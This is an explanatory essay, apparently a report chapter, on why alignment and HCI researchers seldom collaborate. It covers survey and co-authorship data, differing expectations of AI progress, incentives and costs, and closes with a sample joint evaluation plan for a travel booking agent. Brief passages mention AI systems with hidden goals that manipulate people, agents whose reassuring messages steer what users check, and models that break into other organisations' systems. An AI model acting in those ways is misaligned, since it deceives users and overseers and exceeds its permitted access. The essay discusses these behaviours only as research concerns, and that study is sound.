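Between the two booking agents, the separate rates changed greatly in opposite directions. Reporting only the overall harm, 0.8% and 0.9%, would hide both changes. The separate rates also suggest that the next improvement should make the remaining mistakes easier to notice.

They also show which conclusions the data can support. Suppose the team ran each model 30,000 times and recorded 400 responses to a random selection of its mistakes, showing some mistakes to more than one participant. If every observation were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in harm would run from about −0.06 to 0.26 percentage points. The team couldn't claim that retraining had made things worse, but it could be confident that the harm had not halved along with the error rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports on uplift studies state what an experiment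 does and doesn't have the power to show.

Separate rates also stay useful for longer. When a vendor replaces the model, the team can repeat the 30,000 runs without recruiting anyone. If the new model makes blatant mistakes in 0.5% of bookings and subtle ones in 0.2%, the existing miss rates give a provisional harm rate of $0.5\%\times45\%+0.2\%\times95\%$, or about 0.4%. This assumes that users notice the new model's mistakes as easily as the old ones, which the team could check with a small group of participants. If the new model makes a new kind of mistake, the team has to measure its miss rate with participants.

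## Why the communities have seldom worked together, and how to set up joint research

A joint evaluation of a booking agent involves retraining the agent and running it 30,000 times, as well as recruiting several hundred travellers, showing them the agent's mistakes and debriefing them. Few people have learnt to do both, so the work usually takes researchers from both fields. Yet Zhong, who moved from language processing into alignment research in 2021, wrote in 2023 that the alignment and HCI communities shared many goals but were "largely disjoint" and barely talked to each other.

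### How separate they are

Zhong was giving a personal impression, but there are firmer figures for a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers in this sense work mostly on technical problems, such as robustness and alignment, and on long-term risks. Ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability and the harms AI already causes.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then labelled the authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1% of ties between co-authors were within one community. If the authors had chosen each other without regard to community, the share would have been about half.

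The figure may overstate the separation, because the calculation seems either to have left out people who work on both subjects or to have assigned each of them to one side. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328, or about half, had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties were within their own community. The overall share is higher than either because a tie between the communities is included in both communities' percentages but counted only once in the total. These three percentages are consistent only if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, which leaves no separate category for people who work on both.

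The existing links between the communities depend on few people. About 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of all ties that were between the communities fell from 16.9% to 9.3%.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of papers instead of their authorship. They distinguish four ways the two sides can relate to each other. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, the sides ignore each other. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences and committees but follow separate agendas. In critical bridging, they set out their disagreements and work together on shared problems. A language model sorted 3,536 papers, classing 95.4% as disengagement, 72 papers as coexistence, 59 as bridging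 and 32 as confrontation.

However, a paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field. Someone who publishes a better way to search a model for hidden objectives may have no disagreement with ethics researchers and no reason to discuss them. The 95.4% therefore includes ordinary specialisation as well as avoidance.

Both studies are only indirect evidence about HCI. Some HCI research has little to do with fairness, such as a study of whether travellers read a confirmation message, and Roytburg and Miller's twelve conferences did not include CHI or any other HCI conference. Bo and colleagues come closer to a direct measure. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Their "technical" group includes people who work on alignment, interpretability and model evaluation, and their "sociotechnical" group includes HCI researchers, psychologists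 and other social scientists. The technical researchers reported collaborating with other areas significantly less often than the sociotechnical or governance researchers did.

This is still only a self-report, and it doesn't separate HCI from the rest of the social sciences. Of the 93 respondents, 77 said they worked in more than one area. A direct count would take fairly little work. Someone could add CHI and other HCI conferences to Roytburg and Miller's twelve, label the HCI and alignment papers, and count how many authors have papers in both groups.

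### Different expectations of AI progress

Zhong thinks the two communities choose different topics because they have different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. In 2023, Zhong thought it highly probable that companies could automate the most capable human experts on 90% of cognitive tasks within ten years. People who expect this will worry about answers that no rater can judge, while people who expect slower progress have good reason to improve today's rating tasks.

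The same difference appears when people disagree about what an AI system should do. Zhong suggests that HCI researchers might study how to combine conflicting labels, and alignment researchers might try to build AI that helps people negotiate and find common ground. Zhong doesn't consider either choice a mistake. Since nobody knows how fast AI will progress, the field is safer if different researchers plan for different speeds.

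The survey by Bo and colleagues partly tests Zhong's explanation. Respondents rated four risks: the loss of programming skills, the decline of smaller languages, biased decisions, and human extinction. Technical and sociotechnical researchers gave similar ratings of how serious the risks were and how likely they were to have appeared already. These results don't support the explanation, but the question was about particular harms, not the speed of AI progress.

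Another result fits the explanation better. For each risk, respondents used a five-point scale to rate the usefulness of methods that involve people and methods that don't. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how much higher the methods that involve people would score, with a serious, current risk as the baseline.

| Predicted advantage of human methods (points) | Serious, current risk | Serious, future risk | Minor, future risk |
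|---|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical researchers | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Technical researchers | 0.42 | 0.09 | −0.29 |

Both groups found human methods less useful for future risks, so someone who works mainly on those risks will run fewer human studies even if they value HCI as much as anyone else. But the respondents were offered different methods for different risks. One method for studying skill loss was to test employees' programming over time, while one for extinction was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI systems. The respondents may have been judging those particular proposals rather than human methods in general.

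### Incentives

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, gave a different explanation in a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. She thinks HCI could help a lot with alignment, but not in the way that machine-learning researchers want. She compares HCI researchers to a consulting statistician who is asked how to analyse a team's data and replies that the team should have collected different data. Similarly, HCI researchers would want to rethink what a model is for when the team only wanted a better form for its raters.

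Hullman suspects the team could design the rating form without HCI or by borrowing from psychophysics, the study of how people judge what they perceive. She may be overestimating what the team could do without HCI. In the experiments on checking Gemini's sentences, raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, and the developers of an ordinary rating form might easily have included that verdict.

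Hullman sees little incentive for a typical machine-learning researcher to adopt HCI's methods, because the collaboration would be slow and messy in a fast-moving field. A survey by Bo and colleagues offers a way to test this. It asked respondents to rate how much various barriers had affected their own ability to do research with people, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect).

| Barrier to human research | Technical researchers | All respondents |
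|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Effect on publication | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Respondents rated careers and publication lowest. We would expect them near the top if incentives were the main problem. The technical researchers rated them slightly lower than the respondents as a whole did.

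This counts against a simple version of Hullman's explanation, but researchers who cite "lack of time" may still be responding to incentives. As an invented example, if a benchmark paper takes three months and a human study takes nine, a doctoral student could finish twelve benchmark papers or four human studies in three years. If she ran no human studies, she would probably say she had no time, but she would be short of time mainly because her department counts papers. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies and wanted to go back to benchmarks for much the same reason.

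A low average can also hide a few people for whom career worries matter a great deal. One theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "woman" research and think she was there only because of her gender. A student whose advisor cared only about benchmarks was fitting human questions into the thesis while making it look like an ordinary AI project. People who have never considered a human study also can't report that career worries kept them from doing one.

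The sample makes these ratings harder to interpret. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) and through their own networks. About 91% of respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven of the 93 worked in industry. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteered for an interview were probably already interested in human research, and argue that the real divide is therefore wider than their results suggest. That is plausible for attitudes but less clear for barriers, because people who don't want to run human studies may not notice what would have stopped them.

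Hullman puts much of the burden on HCI researchers. In her view, people who want to change another field should first learn enough about it to show what they can add, and for HCI researchers that may mean publishing at machine-learning conferences. One of Bo's interviewees also thought that HCI researchers should approach the safety community instead of waiting for an invitation.

A reader of Hullman's post replied that alignment researchers see the interface as one of many places where an advanced system could fail. The reader thought better design would do little against a system that has a hidden goal and can manipulate people. Hullman answered that HCI covers far more than the final interface. Both are right, but about different failures. An interface can't remove a misgeneralised goal, but HCI also applies to how people rate a model's outputs, and errors in those ratings enter the model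 long before anyone designs its interface.

### What counts as evidence

Bo's interviewees criticised the evidence from both kinds of research. A technical researcher in industry complained about an obsession with single scores from 0 to 100 that measure nothing in particular. A governance researcher called existing randomised trials of people using AI badly designed and poorly controlled. Another technical researcher thought qualitative evidence, such as interviews, might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher insisted "you can still learn a lot from 10 people".

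The last two don't really conflict. Ten interviews may well reveal that travellers skip the confirmation step because it looks like an advertisement, but not how many do.

The ratings suggest that technical researchers lack experience with human studies more than they doubt the studies' value. They rated uncertainty about how to run such studies at 1.9, compared with 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers, and ethics compliance at 1.6, compared with 0.7. Both groups rated doubts about the usefulness and robustness of human studies at 1.1. This fits the predictions above, in which technical researchers still preferred human methods for serious, current risks, though less strongly. Working with a colleague who has run human studies might therefore help technical researchers more than reading another paper on why the studies matter.

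### What it costs

Respondents in every group wanted to do more human research than they did. They preferred field studies, in real settings, to laboratory studies, but field studies are often the most expensive kind. One interviewee said that field studies depend on good partnerships and that even a smaller one might take ten times as long.

Studies of people using AI can cost far more than computational research. In the interviews, one researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a study of people working with AI, using neuroscience methods and estimated to cost $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant.

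These two figures don't show that human studies cost 300 times as much. The first is one person's estimate, which presumably leaves out salaries and clearly doesn't cover training a large model. The second comes from an unusually expensive kind of study. Paying 400 people 15 dollars an hour to take part in a half-hour online experiment costs 3,000 dollars. Such an experiment could measure how often people miss an error in a booking, but not how they behave after a year with the agent.

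The difference in cost may grow. AI agents already search for training methods at about 4 dollars an hour, but they can't replace the travellers. If computational research becomes much cheaper and human research doesn't, a funder who compares projects by papers per dollar will increasingly choose computational ones.

### The same words for different things

The two communities also use the same words differently, including "alignment". Zhong noted that some people take it to mean preventing AI from taking over the world, and others optimising for human ratings. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* lists six goals that researchers often treat as interchangeable: instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values. In that list, "preferences" means what people's behaviour reveals, and "desires" means what they would want if they were rational and well informed.

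Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 travellers ask an agent for the cheapest flight, and it buys each of them a non-refundable ticket. All 100 tickets follow the instruction. Ninety travellers keep theirs, so 90 tickets appear to match revealed preferences. But only 55 travellers would have chosen the ticket if they had known the conditions. One team could report that the agent is 90% aligned and another that it is 55% aligned, and each might blame the other's methods. A larger sample wouldn't make the two figures agree, because the teams would be measuring different things.

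### Remedies and whether anyone has tried them

| Obstacle | Remedy | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations of AI progress | Repeat the same study on successive models | Proposed for uplift trials |
| Slow rewards | Agree on authorship and publications at the start | Used in the sample plan below |
| Unfamiliar methods and few collaborators | Co-supervise students | Proposed; one non-profit funds academic fellowships |
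| Cost | Include participants in grant budgets | Proposed; a grant reviewer has seen some movement |
| Little contact | Hold shared meetings | Yes, with mixed reviews |
| Different words and standards of evidence | Agree on outcome measures before starting | Common in registered trials |

Bo and colleagues recommend co-supervision so that a student's choice of methods doesn't depend on one advisor. They also suggest visiting positions and funded periods in another group. They haven't tested these proposals, but one of their interviewees, who manages policy at a non-profit organisation, has tried something similar by funding fellowships for students at universities. This helps because universities are more independent and have ethics boards, whereas many non-profits and companies have no formal ethics review.

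Co-supervision can fail if the supervisors want different theses. A student could spend two years producing benchmarks for one and interviews for the other, without connecting the two kinds of work. The supervisors should agree at the start on one question that needs both.

Funders can pay for participants, and they also influence what researchers propose by how they describe a grant. Bo and colleagues argue that a call for technical topics discourages researchers from writing human-centred proposals. Their examples of grants aimed mainly at technical safety are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. A grant with a technical emphasis can still allow a study with participants, so applicants should ask whether it covers payments to participants and time for ethics approval. Funders could state this in the call.

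Shared meetings have been the most visible remedy so far. The IASEAI conference brings together safety and ethics researchers from universities, companies and governments. Bo's interviewees valued it, but one thought the safety groups still had the money and the presence, and another said attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". HCI researchers have also invited alignment researchers to their own conference. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) describes a special interest group at CHI 2025 that aimed to create a shared platform for experts from HCI, AI and the social sciences.

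Meetings are easy to arrange, and they give researchers who don't know anyone in the other field a place to start. One interviewee found it hard even to find an entry point into human-centred AI. But people from the two fields can attend the same conference for years and still keep to their own groups. A meeting probably achieves more if two groups agree to test the same model on the same failure than if they issue a joint statement.

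### Two agendas for joint research

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* analyses 411 papers in detail, selected from 2,136 keyword matches among 34,213 publications. The papers date mainly from 2019 to January 2024. The review team included people from HCI, natural language processing and machine learning, and assigned each paper by expertise to either an HCI group or a group for the other two fields.

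They organise joint research around four questions. Which values do people want AI to follow, and how do they express them? How can developers build those values into AI? How do people learn to understand and criticise AI? How do people and society change their behaviour in response to it? The review found that researchers had studied automatic evaluation much more than evaluation with people. It also found little work on learning from implicit feedback, such as the options a user discards.

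The agenda is a useful overview, but it largely keeps the existing division of labour. It addresses the first two questions to AI developers and the last two to HCI researchers and designers, so a team from each group could follow it without ever meeting. The failures in the booking example often involve more than one question. When developers retrain an agent to make fewer blatant mistakes (the second question), users may miss more of the remaining ones (the third), and neither team would discover this alone.

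Chen and colleagues held a two-day workshop to bring the fields together. The 70 participants came from 43 institutions in eight countries, and about half worked in machine learning and half in the social sciences. Two experts with different backgrounds led each topic, and six mixed groups rotated between the topics so that everyone discussed several.

The barrier participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI interact. They also had trouble studying real use, because companies run many of the systems and don't publish the data. Finally, they lacked standard measures, good interaction datasets and long-term studies. The participants had applied to attend a workshop on this subject, so they were hardly typical, but the last two barriers match the difficulties of running a joint evaluation.

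Chen and colleagues propose changing both training and testing. Developers could train models on properties of a whole interaction, such as whether the user relied on the model only when it was right. Evaluators could measure how a person and an AI recover from a failure and divide responsibility. The researchers admit that such training would often need a lot of data from real interactions, which is expensive.

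They also discuss the objection that making people and AI work well together is a problem of workflow design and belongs to HCI. They reply that a model's behaviour can change what users pay attention to, when they check and what they delegate. This is convincing for an agent that writes reassuring messages, since a designer who treats the model as fixed can't stop it from writing them. But not every such problem needs a new model. If travellers overlook a charge because the screen shows it in grey on grey, a designer can fix that without changing the model.

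### Token human studies

Bo and colleagues warn against requiring a human study in every alignment project, which a funder persuaded by these arguments might be tempted to do. They use the term "human-washing" for adding participants superficially, so that research looks valid but lacks the rigour to be valid. If conferences begin to expect human studies before researchers know how to run them, reviewers will receive many weak ones.

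A token study could look respectable but establish little. Suppose a team shows 20 travellers one mistake each, all 20 notice it, and the team reports that users caught every error. If the true miss rate were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result, so the study can't rule out that one user in seven misses such a mistake. It also provides no evidence about other kinds of mistakes.

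Before approving a human study, a funder can ask which decision depends on the result. If the team would release the same model and interface whatever the participants did, the participants serve no purpose. Some alignment projects, such as testing whether a retrained model still breaks into other organisations' systems, don't need participants, and the money for them would be better spent elsewhere.

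### A sample plan

The following plan is for a one-year project to determine whether a travel company should retrain its booking agent, add a payment check to its interface, or do both. The harm is that a traveller pays for something they did not authorise and doesn't cancel in time. All the figures are invented but meant to be realistic.

The HCI lead interviews travellers, designs the interface, obtains ethics approval and runs the sessions with participants. The alignment lead runs the agent without participants, sorts its failures and retrains it. Both leads supervise a doctoral student, who keeps the protocol and works in both research groups. An engineer builds the test system. A statistician who reports to neither lead sets the sample size and analyses the results without knowing which group of participants had which repair.

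| Months | Work | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Interview 12 travellers and define the harm. Both leads then judge the same 50 recorded bookings separately. | They still disagree on more than five bookings after one revision: stop |
| 3–4 | Run the current agent 30,000 times and record each kind of failure. | It never fails: stop, unless the harm is severe enough to justify planted errors |
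| 5 | Show recorded mistakes to 60 travellers on the current interface. | They miss fewer than 5%: drop the new interface and work only on the model |
| 6–8 | Build both repairs and run the retrained agent 30,000 times. | Retraining causes new, serious failures: test only the interface |
| 9–10 | Test all four combinations on 600 travellers. | A participant comes to harm; otherwise, nobody looks at the results early |
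| 11–12 | Repeat the main comparison with 200 new travellers on the latest version of the agent, and publish. | The vendor has withdrawn the model: publish the existing results with its version and dates |

| Item | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Doctoral student, 12 months | 60,000 |
| Two leads, part time | 50,000 |
| Engineer, 4 months | 50,000 |
| Statistician, 10 days | 8,000 |
| 60,000 runs of the agent | 12,000 |
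| Retraining | 10,000 |
| Participants | 16,000 |
| Reserve for repeated recruitment | 6,000 |
| Total | 212,000 |

Payments to participants make up less than 8% of the total, and salaries about 79%. This is consistent with the survey, in which researchers rated time as a larger barrier than funding or participants. The reserve is for recruitment problems. One of Bo's interviewees had to recruit several times after fraudulent participants signed up for a study that required specific qualifications.

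The main experiment has four groups of 150 travellers, and each traveller checks ten bookings that contain three mistakes in total. If each traveller's responses are only modestly correlated with one another, this gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points between two groups' miss rates. The team should find out in the second month whether a smaller difference would change the company's decision, because the experiment would then need more travellers.

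Teams are most likely to skip the first stopping point, because two experts who have just agreed to work together will assume they mean the same thing by "unauthorised". The two leads can judge 50 bookings separately in an afternoon. If one counts a non-refundable fare as a harm and the other doesn't, they can settle the disagreement before anyone builds anything.

Chen and colleagues cite classic research which found that group members tend to discuss what they all know and neglect what only one of them knows. A joint team is especially prone to this, so at the first meeting each lead could write down a few facts that the other probably doesn't know. The alignment lead might note that the reward model is never given the fare conditions, and the HCI lead might note that most travellers read the agent's message on a phone, where the last line is hidden.

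A second person on each side should know the protocol, so that the project can continue if one lead changes jobs. The leads should also agree in the first month to publish the results for all four combinations in one co-authored paper. Either can then write a further paper for their own field. If they published separately first, each could truthfully report a large improvement, but a reader of both papers still wouldn't know whether the company needs to pay for both repairs.
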